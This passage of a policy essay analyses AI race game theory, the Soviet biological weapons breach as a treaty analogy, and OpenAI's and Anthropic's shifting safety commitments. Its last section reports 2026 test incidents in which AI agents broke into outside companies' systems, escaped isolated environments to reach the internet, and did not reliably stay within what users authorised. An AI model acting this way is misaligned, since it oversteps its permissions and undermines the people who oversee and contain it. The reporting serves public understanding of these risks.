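In the bottom row, a frontrunner that races against a pausing laggard raises its chance of winning from 88% to 97%. That gain isn't worth a 15% chance of ruining the victory, even if *C* is zero. A laggard that races against a pausing frontrunner raises its chance from 12% to 38%, so it will pause only if it fears catastrophe much more.

Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends mainly on the laggard. As the gap grows, the lowest *C* at which both might pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. But if the laggard is frightened enough, a wide gap makes the agreement more secure. A frontrunner with a large lead can pause whatever the laggard does, so once *C* passes 3.6, neither side needs to trust the other. Equal players would need a *C* of 8.9 for the same security.

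Sharing the benefits also helps. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal players can agree to pause once *C* passes 0.8, and no longer need trust above 5.9. Making the outcome depend more on luck has a similar effect, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe luck in this model as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it.

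The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, doesn't cancel here because a player that pauses may still win, and its system would be safe. When an equal rival races, pausing lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If *C* is large enough, this small reduction is worth giving up most of the chance of winning.

In the model's moratorium, however, one of the players still builds superintelligence, without any risk, so it isn't an agreement to abstain. If a pause instead meant that nobody built it, and was worth zero to both players, a player that broke the pause would be sure to win and would expect a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It would keep the agreement only if *C* were above 5.7, whereas in the original model equal players could agree to pause once *C* reached 1.6.

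The 15% figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those surveys didn't compare a race with a pause, so they are weak evidence of how much danger a pause would remove.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point out that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and 11 countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. These agreements show that governments take the danger more seriously than before, but not whether they would put *C* at 1 or at 10, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

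### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs that lead people to favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to be disastrous.

War is the most immediate danger. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would have to overcome that country's ability to retaliate, so a rival that saw the system coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what superintelligence would do, but then China wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their energy use would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race too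 close to leave time for safety. Strong security doesn't solve the problem, because an attack becomes more tempting if China can't steal the technology, and the American lead disappears if it can.

A decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely and more serious. The advantage probably depends on very rapid progress, since rivals could catch up if AI improved slowly, and rapid progress gives researchers less time to make each new system safe. Losing control would be more serious because a system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army.

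Even a controlled system could damage the country that built it. Whoever directed it, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming power at home as abroad. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, although protecting democracy is a main reason people give for wanting the United States to win.

This is why Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because of the gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration and didn't estimate.

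Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who believe in sudden military dominance. Someone who expects AGI to spread gradually through the economy, or a company that mainly wants revenue, can reject that belief and still want to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman allow for this, saying that a country might benefit from using AGI widely without having developed it first, and that several superhuman narrow systems might bring similar economic benefits. If so, a country that doesn't expect sudden military dominance has less to gain from breaking an agreement to keep AI narrow.

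*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that solving the alignment problem would not make a race safe. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, rivals could go to war to stop it, rapid change could cause institutions to collapse, or people could gradually hand over control because competition rewarded it. If there were five independent dangers with a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%. Many of the remedies, such as laws and treaties, take time that a race doesn't allow.

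Faster development leaves less time for safety research, even if that research needs more advanced AI to study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

Finally, they question how much the winner would gain. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and that lead would be hard to keep because other countries could steal the model, train their own systems on its answers, or sabotage the data centre. They put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

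### The case for racing

People who favour racing often accept that AGI is dangerous, but argue that losing to an authoritarian rival would be nearly as bad as an AGI catastrophe and much more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses. A government that held this view might race without being reckless or misinformed.

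Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this view. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build the system, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds, because building is half as risky as waiting.

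The conclusion depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be and how likely China is to build AGI if the United States waits. Suppose that likelihood is 20% and either country's system would have a 10% chance of escaping control. Leaving aside the benefits of winning, the United States should then build only if it thinks Chinese dominance is at least 44% as bad as a global catastrophe. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%, the United States should wait even if it considered the two outcomes equally bad. The case for racing therefore depends partly on a prediction that no agreement could reduce the chance that far.

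Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, supports this prediction by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. Countries can own nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation discourages an attack. He argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly built an aligned system. He thinks deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

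Ash is right that retaliation would come too late after a rival had won, so an agreement would depend on verification. But his 50% threshold is too high if the harm from doom is greater than the value of winning. The model in the LessWrong post counts a mutual pause as zero, winning as a gain of *W*, and doom as a loss of *D*. A side that trusts its rival to pause gains from building alone only if the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is less than 50% when *D* is greater than *W*.

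### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is still the common description. Cobben and colleagues, for example, use it for races to build more capable AI, and use the stag hunt for decisions about adopting safe practices. They chose these labels for types of scenario, so their work isn't evidence about which game real developers are in.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the harm from losing to a rival, *L*, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however large it is. *L* doesn't appear in *W*/(*W* + *D*), because a player that builds alone can't lose to its rival.

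However, fear of a rival's victory does change how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If a rival's victory is worth −1, a player should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that the rival will too. If the rival's victory is as bad as doom, the threshold rises to 80%. People who fear a rival's victory are therefore right to demand much stronger assurances, but that fear doesn't show that assurances are useless.

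Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, yet their payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. To account for the dangers they describe, they reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Racing is still better whatever the rival does, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if it races. For the game to stop being a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to reduce the payoff for racing alone to below 3, so that a developer does better by holding back when its rival does. This would be reasonable, since a single racer can also lose control of its system or provoke a war.

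Their conclusion depends instead on a country being able to influence its rival. They doubt that other countries are certain to race, and think cooperation or deterrence could make racing less likely. They are unsure whether a country should race if its rival were certain to. This brings them close to Tan, whose result holds when the rival's decision is settled.

The table below compares the assumptions that lead to these different verdicts.

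| Work | What holding back means | Assumption that carries the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Letting the rival deploy first | The rival will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system | Players race however bad the catastrophe would be |
| Abraham and colleagues | Developing AGI at a more careful pace | One accelerating country creates the whole danger, and somebody always builds AGI | Cooperation can hold if the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone |
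| Roussel and colleagues | Developing superintelligence without risk | Pausing removes a 15% danger, and a player that pauses can still win | A pause can serve both sides if catastrophe is costly enough, but the laggard is harder to persuade |
| Katzke and Futerman | Not building superintelligence | A decisive military advantage would make war and loss of control much more likely | Rational governments prefer restraint if they trust each other enough |
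| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Not building superintelligence | A mutual pause is worth zero, and only the winner's system can cause doom | An agreement can hold once the chance of doom passes a border that may be well below 50% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Not making speed the main aim | A country can make its rival less likely to race | Cooperation is better than racing, unless perhaps the rival is certain to race |

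## The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

These models rely on assumptions about what each side believes about the prize, the danger and its rival. With a real treaty, historians can look for evidence of what each side believed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that spread disease, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the day it took effect. The convention resembles an agreement to keep AI narrow because it banned one product of a science and allowed the rest of that science to continue.

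The convention still let laboratories grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines or prepare defences, which from outside can look much like work on weapons. Britain's original draft would have banned research on weapons and allowed inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

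### Why the United States gave up its weapons first

The United States had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty existed. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, traces the decision to a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested that spring. Laird wanted officials to stop treating chemical and biological weapons as a single subject. President Nixon's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, separated the two. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter attacks and retaliate, but limit its biological work to defensive research.

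American officials saw little military use for biological weapons, since the country already had a nuclear arsenal. The United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, and by 1972 it had destroyed the stockpile. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, it preferred to go without these weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty can restrain a country that badly wants what the treaty forbids.

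### Why the Soviet Union signed and expanded

Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme shortly before they signed the convention in April 1972. Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates it to between 1969 and 1971. The documents that would settle the date and the motives are still secret, so Zilinskas infers much of the leaders' reasoning from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme's civilian branch and were never told about decisions at the top.

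Soviet commanders thought the United States was ahead in nuclear arms, and they feared a war with China, whose army could draw on a much larger population. Zilinskas thinks they hoped to gain an advantage from weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against. But some defence officials considered the existing biological programme ineffective, and unnecessary given the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal, a view close to the American one.

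The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), helped to overcome these doubts. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and saw the military as the best source of money. Former weapons scientists credit him with saying that the party's leaders would ignore an offer of ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but he found that nearly all of those scientists considered Ovchinnikov's influence decisive. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, argued within the military for expanding it.

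The belief that biological weapons gave an advantage therefore came partly from people who would benefit if others shared it. The advantage may also have been exaggerated. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, although war with the United States was the General Staff's greatest concern.

The Soviet Union risked little by signing the convention, because nobody would inspect its laboratories. Signing also suited its foreign policy. At a Politburo meeting in 1971, Leonid Brezhnev reportedly defended better relations with the West as a way to obtain credit and technology while military programmes continued. The country had also treated an earlier treaty as a loose constraint. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union interpreted the Geneva Protocol, which it joined in 1928, as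 a promise not to use biological weapons first, and went on developing them because the protocol banned only their use.

A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter an attack, but Soviet leaders evidently thought it better to keep biological weapons in secret and be seen as having given them up than to run an open programme or actually comply.

### What Soviet leaders believed about American cheating

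Staff at the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but this openness did little to change the official attitude, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial.

American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they sent messages claiming that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

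Accounts differ on how much the false belief mattered. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, thought the belief might have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the American deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These claims could both be true if the belief increased anthrax production but did not affect the decision to have a programme.

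Soviet leaders seem more likely to have known that the Americans had stopped, and to have wanted the weapons anyway, than to have honestly expected the Americans to cheat. Soviet intelligence never located an American programme, yet the Soviet one continued for two decades, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth. But the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained begin in 1986, too late to show what anyone believed in 1971. If the leaders did expect cheating, they were in something like a stag hunt, and inspections of American laboratories might have reassured them, but reassurance would have been useless if they wanted the weapons anyway.

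Soviet leaders depended on reports from people who had a stake in what those leaders concluded. Zilinskas describes how military intelligence exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. A government trying to judge whether a rival was secretly building AGI could have the same problem if its best information came from companies and agencies that wanted to build AGI.

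### The accident at Sverdlovsk

The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a large testing ground. Some sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. An existing industry that made medicines and food supplements gave it a believable cover. Few people even within the government knew about the programme, because officials classified it more highly than the nuclear weapons programme, which was legal.

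Soviet leaders knew that this work could kill their own citizens. In 1937 the deputy director of an earlier weapons institute unknowingly caught plague in an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake to control the danger through distance, and continued the work.

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, and the Soviet state news agency TASS replied in March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying". It called the outbreak natural and the accusation part of an American plan to speed up the arms race.

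American intelligence analysts rejected this explanation, but they couldn't inspect the facility, and the story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the area. People were still debating it publicly nine years later. In April 1988 Einsel, a CIA official, told the agency's deputy director about a public meeting on the incident at the National Academy of Sciences, with others planned at two universities (*Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, 1988).

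Scientists later tested the story by mapping the cases. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Farm animals had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, which contaminated meat would not explain. The article concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility, but by then 15 years had passed and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

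### Exposure without compliance

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials. (Leitenberg dates his defection to late October and Zilinskas to March.) The West learned far more from him than from the accident. In 1990 the two governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991.

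Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing it since November 1986, when the proposals were to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else. Gorbachev's position was weak. His military officials routinely lied to him, several Soviet republics wanted independence, and he had turned for support to hardliners, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

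His response suggests that detection deters a country from cheating only if a heavy enough penalty follows, as in the invented example at the start. The penalty the Soviet Union could expect was probably small. Americans thought biological weapons had little use and did not want to build their own again, so the usual threat in repeated games, that the other side will also break the agreement, had little force. Western governments also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on many other issues, including the reunification of Germany.

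Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to close it and dismiss the officials in charge, but the officials kept their posts. After more scientists defected, Britain and the United States said the programme was still running. In September they persuaded Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which provided for access to Russia's military biological sites.

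Negotiations over that access lasted from 1993 to 1996 and failed. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for obstructing them and Yeltsin for losing interest. American and European programmes that paid to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work did better, because the money also bought access. Three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad could confirm that weapons work there had stopped. After Vladimir Putin took office, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said all the Soviet work had been defensive.

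Members of the convention also tried to negotiate a general system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. The United States had complied with the ban, but it helped block the means of enforcing it. AI companies with valuable secrets could raise the same objection to inspections.

The same Soviet government accepted intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed it in 1987, banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases, watched crews destroy missiles and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. This was easier than inspecting biological facilities because missiles are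 large, easy to count and have no civilian use, and because each government wanted the other's missiles gone. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

Profit is one large difference between biological weapons and AGI. The Soviet Union's biological arsenal earned it no income from customers, and biologists could legally develop medicines. An agreement to keep AI narrow would prohibit a product that companies expect to sell for enormous sums. Their investors would have a reason to oppose the agreement openly, so it might be more likely to end through lobbying and withdrawal than through a secret programme. Commercial cheating would also be easier to notice, because a company can't sell a general system to millions of customers while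 denying that it exists. The company could still use one privately, perhaps to speed up its own research, and a government might help to hide it.

AI development is also harder to hide. The Soviet programme could operate in ordinary-looking institutes, but training the most capable AI models has required large data centres, which Katzke and Futerman think a country would struggle to conceal. Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, both depend on these data centres being detectable. But satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its computers are forecasting the weather or training a general agent. The convention had the same weakness, because legal and illegal work could take place in similar buildings.

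Researchers disagree about how much that weakness matters. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Finding cheating then requires close inspection, which reveals other secrets. AI seems to fit this description well. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He thinks that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. This preparation includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and starting a partial inspection system before governments urgently need a complete one.

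Baker's case is stronger for a ban on very large training runs than for a ban on generality, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge how general a model is. Even a good verification system would have to catch a breach far sooner than the Soviet one was caught. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. That delay was tolerable because nobody used the weapons in a major war, but if Aschenbrenner is right about AI, a delay of even a few months would be too long.

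The danger AGI poses to its maker should give countries a reason to keep an AI agreement. Soviet planners could imagine using biological weapons on an enemy while protecting themselves, but an AGI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. This would discourage cheating only if leaders believed it before they cheated. Some advocates of AI safety hope that a limited disaster would convince them, but Tan's model gives reason to doubt this. The Soviet government protected its biological weapons programme even after a disaster at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of its own citizens.

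## AI companies' promises of restraint under competition, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to hold back in certain circumstances, and their record is the most direct evidence of how AGI developers behave when rivals advance. They promised to step aside for a safer rival, to keep certain safeguards, or to pause until safeguards were ready. Neither promised to keep its AI narrow. Both sell general models, and OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Keeping any of these promises would normally be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AGI for good. If companies can't keep them, a voluntary agreement to keep AI narrow is unlikely to work. But a company that kept them might still refuse to give up AGI.

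### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

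In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that meant this promise would have an enmity close to zero towards a careful rival, so it would have little reason to cut precautions. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, and Roussel and colleagues found that the laggard is usually harder to persuade than the frontrunner.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, judging the rival's values, caution and chances of success, probably without seeing much of its work. In a close race, OpenAI could honestly believe that it was about to win and that the clause didn't apply. The promise would be easiest to keep if OpenAI had fallen so far behind that it had little to give up.

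Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a passage in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denies that the provision exists and Amodei reads it aloud to him. This account relies partly on the notes of Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. If it is right, OpenAI could no longer keep its promise without Microsoft's consent. In a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still presented the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

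OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, nor has it clearly broken it, because no rival has plainly met the conditions. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told employees to release a competing product quickly. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. The Charter didn't require OpenAI to help Anthropic, because neither company was close to AGI, but OpenAI's decision to speed up suggests how hard it would be for the company to step aside.

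*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he doesn't commit the company to stop competing. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) treats this as a major change from 2018. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company hadn't formally withdrawn it.

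Altman didn't justify the change by pointing to competition. Desmarais quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. On this view, it could be dangerous for developers to unite behind one leading project, as the 2018 clause would have required OpenAI to do. The argument is coherent, but it also supports selling general AI to as many customers as possible.

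### Safeguards that depend on a rival's behaviour

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When it introduced this version, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

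The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025), but there is a reasonable case for it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience honest users. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about it.

But several companies could follow the same reasoning. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack each year. A second company that weakens its safeguards might add only one percentage point, because most attackers already have what they need, and it could call that increase insignificant. If five companies each did this, the chance would reach 15%. In Tan's model, a developer similarly stops counting a danger that it expects a rival to create anyway.

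The clause also lets the least careful developer affect everyone else's standards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under it, so there is no evidence yet of how much it would relax its standards or how strictly it would apply its own conditions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by promising to stop its own development, whatever its rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) focused on catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratories' biosafety levels for dangerous microbes, and required higher levels for more capable models.

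For the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic explained its Responsible Scaling Policy as an if-then commitment. If a system showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until it had the right safeguards. When Anthropic announced the policy, it acknowledged that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

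The promise did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 it activated its third safety level for some models, adding software that checks users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) said that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. These are the company's own judgments, but they suggest that a developer can keep a promise in a competitive market if the cost is reasonable, and may persuade rivals to make similar ones.

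Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before it removed the pause. In 2023 it promised to write the measures for level four before it reached level three. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, and level four was still largely undefined in February 2026. In May 2025, the month it activated level three, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users accessing an unguarded one.

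These explanations may be sound, but they have nothing to do with competitors. Anthropic also missed some of its own procedural requirements, including a set of tests that it finished three days late, and disclosed these lapses in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The changes to the safety levels matter more than that trivial delay, because they show that a company that writes its own rules can relax them as the deadline for meeting them approaches.

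### Why Anthropic removed the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

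The cautious developer in the invented example at the start joined a race for much the same reason. Anthropic adds that a responsible company does good by staying at the front. This is plausible, but it can justify almost any amount of racing by a company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too great a disadvantage, not because it had already paused and lost ground.

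Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had found the policy's thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

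Some of the higher safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop for years while it waited for that help. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company gave its reasons as "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

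Anthropic replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on its position relative to competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
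| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No delay |

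Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, in which people most want an agreement, but it follows from the others. The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in the 2013 model, which takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The second is a promise to cooperate if everyone else does, as in a stag hunt, but the evidence it requires would be hard to get. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five competitors would cooperate, and they acted independently, it would be only 59% sure that all five would. The company says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

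Inspectors could supply some of that information. If Anthropic had good enough evidence that every rival was being careful, its own policy would require it to be at least as careful, though it could rewrite the policy again. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause when no rule requires it to.

GovAI, a research group on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Thezvi also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

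The revision gave other developers a reason to doubt that Anthropic would still cooperate once doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, and that it published the change together with its reasons. It was far more open than the Soviet government had been about its biological weapons, but explaining a decision after making it doesn't help a rival that had relied on the promise.

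### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work within months of removing its promise to pause, and so did OpenAI. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

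Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting all training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found software flaws that let them escape isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also barred internet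 access during the training of its most advanced models, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, so shelving it was a more expensive form of restraint than postponing a training run.

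In November Anthropic announced a longer delay, pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said it needed the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that more than 100 people would move, after dozens already had, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

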